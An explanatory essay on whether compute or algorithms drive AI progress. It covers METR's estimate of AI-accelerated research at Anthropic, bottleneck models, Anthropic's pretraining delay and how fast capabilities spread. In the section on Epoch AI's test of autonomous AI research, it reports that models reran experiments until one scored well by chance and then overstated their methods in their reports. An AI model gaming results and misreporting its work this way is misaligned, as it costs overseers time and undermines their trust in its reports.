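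The size of the speedup is also uncertain. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that a single jump when Mythos arrived, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, fits the data quite well. One unusually large model could cause such a jump. METR rejects the idea that there was only a jump, and dprkay agrees that the slope also changed, but would put the increase for much of 2026 nearer 1.5× than 2×, though the error bars are wide enough for either figure.

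OpenAI's loss began to fall seven times as fast in 2026, but capability indices show no matching change of trend. Its scores also rose for almost three years while its loss stayed flat, so a forecaster who used either measure alone would have misjudged the other. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a hypothesis from METR researchers that models differ in how much they gain from producing more tokens. Benchmark scores include this gain, but pretraining loss doesn't. dprkay suggests that the index may also tend to produce straight lines because people design new benchmarks in response to the latest models.

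### The evidence that computing did most of the work

Kaplan generalizes from Anthropic's experience that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years. Most Claude models of 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, only about 40 times what PaLM used four years earlier. Over those four years, algorithmic gains of 3× a year would multiply efficiency 81-fold, and gains of 6× a year about 1,300-fold. Kaplan's claim therefore fits even the more cautious measurements of algorithmic progress.

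An MIT study reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They wanted to know whether leading developers have proprietary techniques that others lack, and used a regression to explain each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning:

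**ln(score ÷ (1 − score)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(training compute) + period + developer + model**

The left-hand side is the log-odds of a right answer, which keeps rising as scores approach 100%. Ten times as much computing adds 0.79 to the log-odds. The period term measures progress shared by all developers, the developer term measures the effect of a company's own techniques, and the last term is the remainder specific to each model. Dividing any term by 0.79 converts it into powers of ten of computing. For example, shared progress of 0.69 has the same effect as using about 7.5 times as much computing (10^(0.69 ÷ 0.79)).

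The study then compared the best model from its first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best from its last, GPT-4.5. The score rose from 30% to 85%, or by 2.5 in log-odds. Computing added 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and company techniques 0.3, while the model-specific term subtracted 1.3. Computing's contribution alone was therefore larger than the whole rise. In the regression, computing accounted for 77% of Llama 2 70B's performance and 88% of GPT-4.5's.

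Methods mattered much more for small models. Among the major developers, the computing needed to reach a score of about 15% fell 50-fold. Companies also differed widely in efficiency. Microsoft got 60 times as much out of its computing as small developers did, while DeepSeek got only 2.3 times as much, which is surprising for a company known for efficient training. The measure includes any advantage from learning from a stronger "teacher" model or preparing for particular tests, and it may reward small specialised models more than general skill.

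The result for the frontier depends heavily on which two models mark its start and end. Most of computing's apparent dominance comes from starting with Llama 2, which was well behind the frontier. Llama 2 took about 8 × 10²³ FLOP to train, a third of what PaLM had used the year before, and it scores 12 points lower on Epoch AI's index than GPT-4, which had come out four months earlier. By the study's figures, training compute then grew 5,000-fold in 19 months, or about 200× a year, whereas Epoch AI puts the growth for leading models at about 5× a year. At that rate, compute would have grown about 13-fold over the 19 months. By the study's own coefficient, that would add 0.9 to the log-odds, only a little more than the 0.7 from shared algorithmic progress.

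The study also leaves out ten reasoning models, including o1, because its data do not cover the computing these models use when they answer. The omission is reasonable, but it excludes the improvement that mattered most in Kaplan's comparison. Mertens and colleagues report that when they include these models, progress at the frontier depends less on scale, although scale remains the largest factor.

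### Could the compute estimates be wrong?

Kaplan says public estimates of the computing used to train Claude models have typically been too high. Mertens and colleagues had to rely on such estimates for the large closed models, and took them all from one website, LifeArchitect.ai. Its estimate for GPT-4.5 is about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, eight times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4.

If this figure is ten times too high, then with the same coefficient, computing's contribution to the rise falls from 2.9 to 2.1, and the unexplained penalty falls from 1.3 to 0.5. If GPT-4.5 took only 10²⁶ FLOP, the contribution falls to 1.7 and the penalty disappears. The penalty itself suggests an overestimate, because overestimating a model's computing makes the model look less efficient than it is. But GPT-4.5 may also have used its computing inefficiently, as one would expect from Kaplan's comparison with o1.

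Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis without the models whose figures came from the website, and computing remained the main source of gains at the frontier. So mistaken estimates can't explain the whole disagreement. But this check is limited because it drops the large closed models, which the dispute is mostly about. The choice of Llama 2 as a starting point and the exclusion of reasoning models matter at least as much as any error in the estimates.

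Overestimates would affect other studies too. Suppose analysts have the right figure for a company's 2024 model but think its 2026 model took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP when it took 10²⁶. They will credit computing with a factor of 5 that belongs to better methods. Over two years that is √5, or about 2.2× a year, so if they measured an algorithmic gain of 3× a year, the true gain would be 6.7×. If both estimates were too high by the same factor, the estimated growth rate of computing would still be correct. Kaplan's statement therefore makes the higher published rates of algorithmic progress more plausible only if that factor has grown over time.

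Anthropic may still need a lot of computing despite his figures. He calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. That and modest training runs could both be true if researchers use most of the compute for experiments. As with DeepSeek-V3, the computing used in a final training run is a poor guide to how much a company needed in total, or to how easily a newcomer could follow.

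### What the companies gain from disclosure

Both companies have reasons to favour the measures they chose. Loss makes OpenAI's recent progress look spectacular, and outsiders can't check the results because OpenAI tests on its own private code. Pachocki also wants each company to agree not to pass certain limits, based partly on perplexity, until it can monitor its systems well enough. If Ivanov's result held for closed models, such limits could at most halve the rate of progress, since post-training would continue.

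However, the same data show almost three years without much improvement in pretraining, which OpenAI had no obvious reason to advertise. Pachocki acknowledges that competitors can learn from the figures where the company stands. An unflattering disclosure is easier to believe, so the evidence for the plateau is stronger than the evidence that the steep fall reflects a lasting change.

Anthropic benefits if investors and potential employees believe that good research matters more than the largest computers. Low figures for training compute would also put most of its 2026 models below any legal threshold set at 10²⁶ FLOP. Kaplan was also criticising a rival's proposal, and his sharpest example came from OpenAI's own models. That example is still his best evidence because it doesn't depend on trusting Anthropic. OpenAI published the losses, and the four models rank in the same order on Epoch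 AI's scores. His statements about Anthropic's training compute have no such independent support.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies also report how they allocate their computing, and says Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal data. An evaluator who could see every model's loss and training compute could fit a scaling curve for each year's methods and directly measure how much of each improvement came from using more compute.

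## If one driver stalls, can the other carry progress alone?

How much computing and algorithms each contributed to past progress is not enough to predict what would happen if one of them stopped improving. If researchers need ever more computing to improve algorithms, a halt in computing growth would also slow algorithmic progress. If AI systems can do the research themselves, algorithms might keep improving on existing chips. If researchers instead run out of ideas, progress depends on how long companies can keep buying more computing.

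### When computing slows down

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models how slower growth in computing would affect METR's time horizon, the length of software task that an AI agent has a 50% chance of completing. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, while the computing OpenAI used for research and training also grew at a steady rate.

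In their model, the time horizon depends on effective compute, and the growth of algorithmic efficiency depends on how much computing researchers have for experiments:

**growth rate of algorithmic efficiency ∝ E^λ ÷ A^β**

If experiment compute stays fixed, algorithmic progress keeps slowing because ideas get harder to find as algorithms improve. Steady progress requires E^λ to rise as fast as A^β, where E is experiment compute, A is algorithmic efficiency, λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. In the long run, the logarithm of A therefore grows λ/β times as fast as the logarithm of E. An estimate for OpenAI puts that ratio at about 0.95, so ten times as much experiment compute eventually makes algorithms about nine times as efficient.

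Whitfill and colleagues also estimate that ten times more effective compute makes the time horizon 2.8 times longer. Ten times more computing for both training and experiments would therefore eventually make it about 7.7 times longer. Roughly half of that gain, on a logarithmic scale, would come through better algorithms.

The time horizon's growth rate is therefore proportional to that of computing. Suppose a company's computing has been growing 5× a year. If its budget then freezes and only cheaper chips add computing, growth falls to 1.5× a year. On a logarithmic scale that is a quarter as fast, so the time horizon doubles every 28 months instead of every seven.

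Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's spending projections, under which computing grows at about its historical rate until 2028 and then more slowly. AI agents would reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the old trend implies. An 80% success rate would come seven years later than the trend implies. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the growth they require comes after the slowdown. If growth halves, a milestone that was expected one year after the slowdown arrives one year late, and one that was expected five years after it arrives five years late.

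The evidence for this proportionality is thin. Both quantities grew at constant rates for six years, which would look the same whether or not one caused the other. The study therefore compared models of different sizes within Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 families, where the algorithms stayed the same. A single slope fitted both families well, but the gains levelled off a little among the largest models, and the study does not present the test as decisive.

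The model also leaves out researchers. When Whitfill and colleagues added them, with about two-thirds of the weight on labour and one-third on experiment compute, the result hardly changed. Halving the growth of computing slowed the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%, because OpenAI's staff was growing by only 1.6× a year. By the same formula, if computing stopped growing, research labour would have to grow about 60-fold every year to keep the doubling time at seven months. No company can hire people that fast, but a company might be able to run that many AI researchers.

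### A ceiling on the speed of research

How much those AI researchers could achieve depends on how well labour can replace experiments. Economists often describe such a trade-off with a production function called CES, for "constant elasticity of substitution". Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) applies it to AI research:

**speed of algorithmic progress = (½ × K^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1 ÷ ρ)**

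K is the computing available for research, and L is research labour, whether human or AI. Both equal 1 today, so today's speed is also 1. The parameter ρ sets how easily one can substitute for the other. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows, so with K still at 1, the speed can never exceed (½)^(1 ÷ ρ). With ρ at −0.2, the ceiling is 2⁵, or 32 times the current pace, even with an unlimited number of superintelligent researchers.

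The table shows how the speed changes when labour grows and computing does not.

| ρ | 10× labour | 100× labour | 1,000× labour | 100,000× labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 2.4× | 3.9× | 4.9× | 5.5× | 5.7× |
| −0.2 | 2.8× | 6.0× | 10× | 20× | 32× |
| −0.1 | 3.0× | 7.7× | 18× | 66× | 1,024× |
| 0 | 3.2× | 10× | 32× | 316× | no ceiling |

Epoch AI had used this kind of calculation to argue against a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI algorithms faster and faster without new hardware. It cited an estimate for American manufacturing that corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. At that value, research could never reach six times today's speed, and it would slow down again as ideas became harder to find. Other economic estimates of ρ range from about −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the maximum speedup between roughly 2× and 100×.

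### Does a factory tell us anything about a laboratory?

Forethought doubts that those estimates apply to AI research. They come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, while an intelligence explosion would multiply labour by many powers of ten. They also tend to cover only the effects within a year or so. Over longer periods, firms reorganise production around whichever input is plentiful, and estimates of ρ are closer to zero. Millions of fast AI researchers might reorganise a laboratory in weeks.

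Economic studies also account for extra workers but not for more capable ones. In a survey that Forethought cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone in their field were as good as the best person in it instead of the median. Their median answer was six times, which would exceed the ceiling implied by the manufacturing figure without adding any researchers. But this is a guess by only eight people, who may have overrated talent.

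Researchers need experiments to improve algorithms, and better algorithms reduce the computing each experiment needs, so a laboratory with a fixed number of chips can still run more of them. A sceptic can reply that only experiments near the size of the largest training runs count, and that a fixed stock of chips limits how many of those a laboratory can run. Forethought answers that such experiments have become much rarer over the past ten years, because the largest runs have grown faster than the world's supply of computing, yet algorithms have kept improving. But the number of researchers grew enormously over the same years, which may have made up for part of the loss.

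In 2025 the economists Whitfill and Wu fitted the CES function to data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. When they measured all the computing available for research, labour was a good substitute for it. When they instead measured how many near-frontier experiments that computing could support, labour and computing were strong complements. Their answer therefore depends on whether small experiments are good enough. If the most valuable algorithms show their advantage only at scale, as some past ones did, better algorithms may not carry progress far without more computing.

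A high ceiling on algorithmic efficiency would not be enough for progress to accelerate without more hardware. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, but the next doubling is harder to achieve. With the figures for OpenAI that Whitfill and colleagues use, doubling labour alone eventually supports only a 1.6-fold gain in efficiency, so the process would fade. If better algorithms also double the number of experiments, the gain is 1.9-fold, just short of the doubling needed. Forethought thinks the returns are comfortably high enough for progress to accelerate if there is no hard ceiling. The uncertainty in each of these estimates is far larger than the gap between 1.9 and 2, so the disagreement can't be settled from them.

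Forethought thinks ρ probably lies between −0.2 and 0, where the ceiling has little effect until labour has grown greatly. The table supports this at 10× labour, but at 1,000× the results for −0.2 and 0 already differ by a factor of three. Forethought gives a 10 to 40% chance that effective compute will at some point grow 100,000-fold in less than a year without more hardware.

### The acceleration at Anthropic

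The best evidence on whether AI labour already speeds up research comes from METR's eleven-week investigation at Anthropic. METR estimated that between October 2025 and October 2026 the company improved its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in the previous 18 months. The central estimate from Anthropic's benchmark index was 1.9×, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5× to 2.8×.

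Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimated speedup ranges from 1.1× to 2.9× depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4× when the analysis includes other companies' models. The speedup still surprised people who follow the subject closely. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected 1.15× to 1.3× for the year, according to Mowshowitz.

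METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it thought other causes had mattered more when the acceleration began in late 2025. It also saw no bottleneck that would stop research from speeding up further over the next year. Anthropic redacted the reasons for both judgments.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have multiplied researchers' effective labour by much more than two. Growth in training compute has not sped up, so if it used to supply half of the progress, algorithms must now improve three times as fast to double the total. Researchers also need computing to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally and ρ is 0, the speed of algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour, so a threefold speedup takes nine times as much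 labour.

Cotra estimates that the required increase was between four and nine times when the acceleration began, a range that allows for uncertainty about the speedup. She thinks it may be about ten times by now, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report that AI makes them about 12 times as productive, which is close to her current estimate, but people are poor judges of their own productivity.

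A controlled experiment gives a smaller number for a narrower question. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, using one of two randomly assigned Anthropic models. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight with Opus 4.6, a speedup of 1.8×. Because this compares two AI models, the gain over working without AI would be larger. But the task had a clear numerical goal, and choosing what to work on is a large part of real research.

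### How much of it was extra computing?

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but the computing used for experiments remains a possible cause. Denain and Wu of Epoch AI point out that before the final training run, a company also uses computing to test ideas at various scales, generate data and train models it never releases.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that this kind of computing accounts for a large part of what METR credits to AI. He uses a formula from Greenblatt:

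**software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45**

Suppose AI makes each of a company's researchers twice as productive. With the same amount of computing, progress would speed up by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.46. But the company would also have twice as many ideas to test, which would make each of its research chips more valuable. If extra chips cost no more than earlier ones, the company would do best to double its research compute too. That would speed up progress by a further factor of 2^0.45, or about 1.37, making it twice as fast overall.

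By this estimate, AI labour accounts for 55% of the combined effect and research compute for 45%. If we apply this split to METR's 80%, AI labour accounts for 44% of the acceleration, research compute for 36% and other causes for the remaining 20%. A doubling of progress is then the product of 1.36× from AI labour, 1.28× from research compute and 1.15× from other causes.

The weak point is the price of extra computing. Anthropic has to buy more chips or divert them from training and customers, and either may become more costly as it takes more. If rising costs made the company hold back, AI's share would be larger. Tadepalli calculates that AI's share would reach 80% only if the cost of an additional unit of computing rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling. The company would then have made less than a third of the adjustment that his simpler calculation recommends. He finds this hard to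 believe because dividing up its chips is among the company's most important decisions.

Nobody outside Anthropic can check how much its research compute rose. Its total compute spending reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. But that total includes compute for serving customers, and its growth has been steady at 4× a year rather than accelerating. Tadepalli infers the increase in research compute from what a sensible company would do, and some of METR's interviews are consistent with this. One researcher said the team was now limited only by ideas and compute, not by code.

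METR and Tadepalli could both be right, because they may be answering different questions. If Anthropic bought the extra research compute only because AI had given it more ideas to test, most of the acceleration would not have happened without AI. But an estimate of what AI could do with a fixed stock of chips should exclude that extra compute. In the example above, excluding it reduces the speedup from the same AI assistance from 2× to 1.46×. Tadepalli's figure is therefore the better guide to what would happen if compute stopped growing.

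### Can AI find the next method without people?

People directed all the work that METR measured at Anthropic. To replace missing computing on the scale that the slowdown model requires, AI would have to do much of the research alone. Epoch AI tested whether it can, and Owen and Bye (2026) report the results in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* The researchers chose a recent human invention, a post-training method called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. They gave two models 3,000 hours of chip time each, without internet access, and asked them to invent a method that would beat a strong existing one. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper.

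Neither model came close to matching SDPO. On a generous reading, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but its method made training much slower, and at equal running times the figure was 15%. The improvement seems to have come from methods Sol had already learned. Anthropic's Fable 5 produced no useful improvement. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until a run scored better by chance, then wrote reports that made their methods sound more original and effective than they were. Each false success of this kind takes a person time to uncover, which reduces the labour that AI saves.

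The SDPO paper was probably in the training data of newer models, but they did not match its result either. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding SDPO from memory, while Fable 5.1 abandoned its attempt to rebuild it after several bad experiments. So part of the difficulty was making a known idea work, which is closer to integration than to insight.

The test covered only one method, and the models had a modest budget by the standards of a leading laboratory. Still, it shows that in 2026 AI could greatly speed up a research team but did poorly as a researcher on its own. As long as this is true, the supply of people who can choose and check ideas limits how far AI labour can substitute for computing.

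### If the ideas run out

In Ho and colleagues' benchmark study, better algorithms and data supplied a little over half of the yearly gain in capability among the best models. If those improvements stopped, progress would continue at a little under half its former speed as long as companies kept enlarging their training runs at the same rate.

The two cases therefore differ. A halt in computing growth would also leave researchers short of computing power for experiments, whereas companies can buy more chips without new ideas. But they need money to do so, and investors and customers may be less willing to pay for models that improve half as fast.

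Leading companies can still expand faster than the industry as a whole. Epoch AI points out that they use only part of the world's AI computing, so they can take a larger share of it for a few more years. After that, their growth will depend on how many chips the world produces. Companies already spend close to $1 trillion a year building AI capacity, and Epoch AI thinks speeding this up would take dramatic economic changes. Anthropic could reach the limit soon. If its annual spending on computing grew 4× a year, it would rise from about $40 billion to $640 billion in two years and more than $2.5 trillion in three.

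Electricity may also limit the size of training runs. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the largest feasible training run in 2030 would be about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, with power as the tightest constraint and chip production as the second tightest. That is 400 times the estimated training compute of Grok 4. If training runs kept growing 5× a year, they would reach that size in 2029.

If algorithms stopped improving now, at perhaps 730 times their 2020 efficiency, a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would provide roughly 1.5 × 10³² FLOP of effective compute. That is 15 times the median for Cotra's short-horizon anchor, but about 1/200 of the median for her medium-horizon anchor. Whether more computing alone could make general intelligence feasible therefore depends on which of her anchors is closest to the truth.

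### Physical limits and idle chips

Two computer scientists disagreed in December 2025 about whether hardware could take AI even that far. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, Tim Dettmers of Carnegie Mellon University argued that forecasters forget that computation is physical. A chip has to move data to where it does the arithmetic, and moving it further takes more time and energy. He thought graphics chips' performance per dollar had stopped improving much around 2018, and that later gains came from tricks that work only once, such as using less precise numbers. Since each further step in ability takes exponentially more resources, he expected scaling to last only another year or two.

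Dan Fu of the University of California, San Diego, replied in *Yes, AGI Can Happen* that developers were far from fully using the hardware they already had. Leading training runs achieved only about 20% of the arithmetic their chips could theoretically do. He added that the models then available lagged behind hardware progress, because developers had trained them on older, smaller clusters than those under construction.

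DeepSeek-V3's training run, though famous for its efficiency, supports Fu's point about idle capacity. The model uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so by the 6 × N × D rule its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. In 2.8 million GPU-hours, its H800 chips could have done about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 8-bit precision, so DeepSeek used about 17% of the theoretical maximum.

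But better utilisation is also a one-time gain. Raising it from 20% to 40% doubles the useful computing, which equals about five months of growth at 5× a year. Even going from 20% to perfect utilisation, which no one can achieve, would equal only one year of growth. Fu's argument shows that existing chips allow further progress, but the possible gain is small compared with the factors of 1,000 or more that separate current training runs from Cotra's middle anchors.

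Dettmers's claim about prices fits badly with Epoch AI's figures for 2023 to 2025, which show rapid gains even after correcting for the use of lower-precision numbers. His warning about resources looks stronger, because budgets for training runs cannot keep multiplying for long. The two years he allowed for scaling run until the end of 2027.

### Six weeks without pretraining

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to work on security and alignment. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project modelled the delay and found that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) of the same group calls Amodei's plan a step in the right direction, but argues that making the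 risk very small would take many years of slowdown.

Most of the six weeks is still useful, because Anthropic is continuing its smaller experiments. The chips intended for pretraining can run more of these or do more reinforcement learning on existing models. The postponed run can use whatever researchers have learned by then. If algorithmic efficiency grows 6× a year, it rises by about 23% in six weeks, so the delayed model should be somewhat better.

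What the company does lose is the new model's help with research during those weeks. If the new model would have made research s times as fast as the current one does, the loss is:

**days lost = days of delay × (1 − 1 ÷ s)**

If the new model makes research 1.06 times as fast (s = 1.06), a 42-day delay sets research back about 2.4 days, close to the forecasters' median. If the model doubled the speed of research, the same delay would set it back 21 days. By this simple formula, which is not the forecasters' model, a delay has little effect on progress while each model is only slightly more useful to researchers than the one before. A delay at one company also doesn't slow its rivals, which may reach dangerous capabilities first.

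Another of Amodei's measures could have a larger effect, although the wait is shorter. Anthropic promises that for 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research on more capable AI. Häggström (2026) quotes this promise in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* and considers it hopelessly inadequate. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) added such waits to the AI Futures Project's model. In the model, a 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days, and a 60-day wait by 126.

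The waiting period slows progress more than the pretraining delay does because it applies to every new frontier model, including later ones that may speed up research much more. The time lost is still less than the sum of the waits. Häggström supposes that there might be six more generations of Claude between the start of rapid self-improvement and a critical level of ability, and six full waits of 14 days would come to 84 days. But Gould and Bostock explain that researchers lose only part of each wait, since they keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly behind.

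The pretraining delay would slow progress more if further gains depended on a better base model. If Anthropic had already got most of what reinforcement learning could add to its current one, extra experiments would make up for little of the lost time. A halt in computing would be far more serious than this delay, because Anthropic has only changed what it does with its chips for six weeks. It still has as many as before and is buying more.

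## How do hardware costs change the number of teams that can get there?

How much one company's delay matters depends on how many rivals could reach the same point without that company. As computing gets cheaper and algorithms improve, the cost of training a system to a given level of capability falls, and more teams can afford it. But the leaders benefit from the same changes, so a small team can do more every year without getting closer to them.

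### Access and performance

As computing becomes more efficient, more teams can reach a given capability, and each team can build a better system on the same budget. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, call these the access effect and the performance effect. They imagine a large company, a smaller company and an individual, each with a fixed budget, and a capability that none of them can afford at first. As efficiency improves, the large company reaches it, then the smaller one, then the individual. By the time the individual gets there, the large company has a much better system.

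Past costs show both effects. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. GPT-3 cost OpenAI at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic said it could match the model for a tenth of the price. But leading the field became more expensive. About three years after GPT-3, GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million, about 20 times as much.

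The cost of training a model to a fixed capability is still falling, while the cost of the largest training runs is still rising. If hardware price-performance grows 1.5× a year and algorithmic efficiency 3×, the cost of a fixed capability falls 4.5× a year. Spending on the largest training runs has grown about 3.5× a year. At these rates, a capability that costs $200 million to train today would cost about $10 million in two years, while a leading run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $12 billion. Cheaper hardware alone would take almost six years to cut the cost of a fixed capability tenfold. Cheaper hardware and better algorithms together would take about 18 months, so algorithms account for most of the new entrants.

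### The price of 10²⁶ FLOP

An Nvidia H100 chip can do at most about 10¹⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP) per second. If a team gets 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second from each chip, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours. That is equivalent to 29,000 chips running for 100 days. At $2 per chip-hour, the run costs about $140 million.

Two dollars an hour is too low for an H100 in late 2026. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that H100s actually rented for $2.74 an hour in mid-October, while the median advertised price was $3.53. At those prices, the run would cost $190 million or $245 million. Newer chips don't necessarily make it cheaper. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives $9.52 an hour for a B200, which is about 2.25 times as fast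 as an H100 at the same precision. A team that used B200s as efficiently as H100s would pay about $290 million. Rents depend on demand as well as on what a chip can do, and Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. A team that rents may therefore wait longer for cheap computing than the trend in chip prices suggests.

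The final run is only part of the cost. This example uses invented assumptions. Experiments and failed runs use twice as much computing as the final run, and the staff costs $150 million. Ten teams in the world could pay the total cost, and the number of teams that could pay doubles whenever that total halves. The table shows what happens if algorithms become ten times as efficient.

| | Today | After a tenfold efficiency gain |
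|---|---|---|
| Final run at $2.74 an hour | $190 million | $19 million |
| Experiments | $380 million | $38 million |
| Staff | $150 million | $150 million |
| Total | $720 million | $207 million |
| Teams that can pay | 10 | 35 |

If computing were the only expense, 100 teams would qualify instead of 35. Each further gain in efficiency helps less, because salaries become a larger share of the total cost. The calculation assumes that every team with the money has people who can do the work. Pilz and his co-authors point out that a very large training run is a hard engineering problem, and that access to chips doesn't guarantee a good model.

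### Counting models above a line

Forecasts also show the number of models growing much faster above a fixed compute threshold than near the moving frontier. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030, but only 11 models released in 2030 with at least a tenth of the largest run's compute. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) projected between 103 and 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, but only 14 to 16 a year near the frontier.

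These forecasts are weaker evidence than they look. Epoch AI extrapolated the number of models near the frontier from a weak historical trend and used the result as an input. It forecasts 61 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030 in its cautious scenario, where investment levels off and only one or two developers keep up, and 528 in its most expansive one. The forecasts also count models, and one company can train several. Since Anthropic has disclosed that most of its 2026 models used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, analysts may have misjudged whether some models exceed that threshold.

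### How far behind are the followers?

Open-weight models give a more direct measure of access, because anyone with enough chips to run one can use it without paying to train it. In December 2026, Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. Epoch AI found that the lag on its own index had averaged four months since January 2026.

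The followers are further behind in some fields. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months. The UK's AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months when it tested the Chinese model GLM-5.2, compared with six to ten months in its earlier tests. The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can prepare for public tests, so the private figure is probably the better guide to general ability.

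A single release can also change the size of the gap. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses the same index as Raschka, finds the widest gap, almost ten months, at the release of DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. The comparison of public and private benchmarks finds the smallest gap around January 2025, when DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1. Both findings can be right, because R1 added reasoning training to V3 and closed most of the gap in a month.

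A three-month lag corresponds to a small gap in compute. If the leaders' training compute grows 5× a year and algorithmic efficiency 3×, their effective compute doubles in about three months, so a follower three months behind has about half as much. A follower six and a half months behind has a little less than a quarter. Some followers have a far smaller share of the leaders' chips than that, and probably make up the difference with the shortcuts that inflate catch-up rates, such as distillation. Because those shortcuts require a leader to copy, they don't increase the number of teams that could be first to reach general intelligence.

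### Do diminishing returns close the gap?

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that even a team whose budget never grows will almost catch up. They compare such a "meek" developer, who always spends $1,000 on training, with a leader who starts at the same level and multiplies spending by about 3.6 every year. Both benefit from cheaper hardware (1.4× a year) and better algorithms (2.8×). The difference in loss is then:

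**gap = 1070 × (meek effective compute)^−0.155 − 1070 × (leader's effective compute)^−0.155**

Both terms shrink towards zero as effective compute grows, so the gap has to close eventually. Avoidable loss is the part of the loss that more computing can remove. With a starting point of 10²⁰ FLOP, the formula gives these results.

| Year | Leader's budget | Leader's avoidable loss | Meek developer's avoidable loss | Gap |
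|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 3.3 | $67,000 | 0.22 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 15 | $195 billion | 0.002 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

The gap is widest after 3.3 years, or after about ten years with the exponent from Kaplan's older scaling law. The argument is therefore little help in predicting when a small team would benefit.

A small gap in loss can matter a great deal. In OpenAI's figures, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differ by 0.08. OpenAI measured that on its own code, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the gap of 0.09 in year 10 is not negligible. The meek developer also falls further behind in time, reaching the leader's year-5 level in about year 10 and the leader's year-10 level in about year 19. Open-weight developers have stayed within months of the frontier, so they are not meek in this sense. Either their budgets must have grown,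 or the leaders' work must have helped them.

Gundlach and his co-authors collected mixed data on whether cheaper and smaller models are catching up with the best ones. On a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, the best models priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens were quickly catching up with the best models at any price. But the gap between models of a fixed size and the best models overall seemed constant or growing. Price comparisons show who can use a capable model, not who can train one, because a company that sells a cheap model may have spent heavily on training it.

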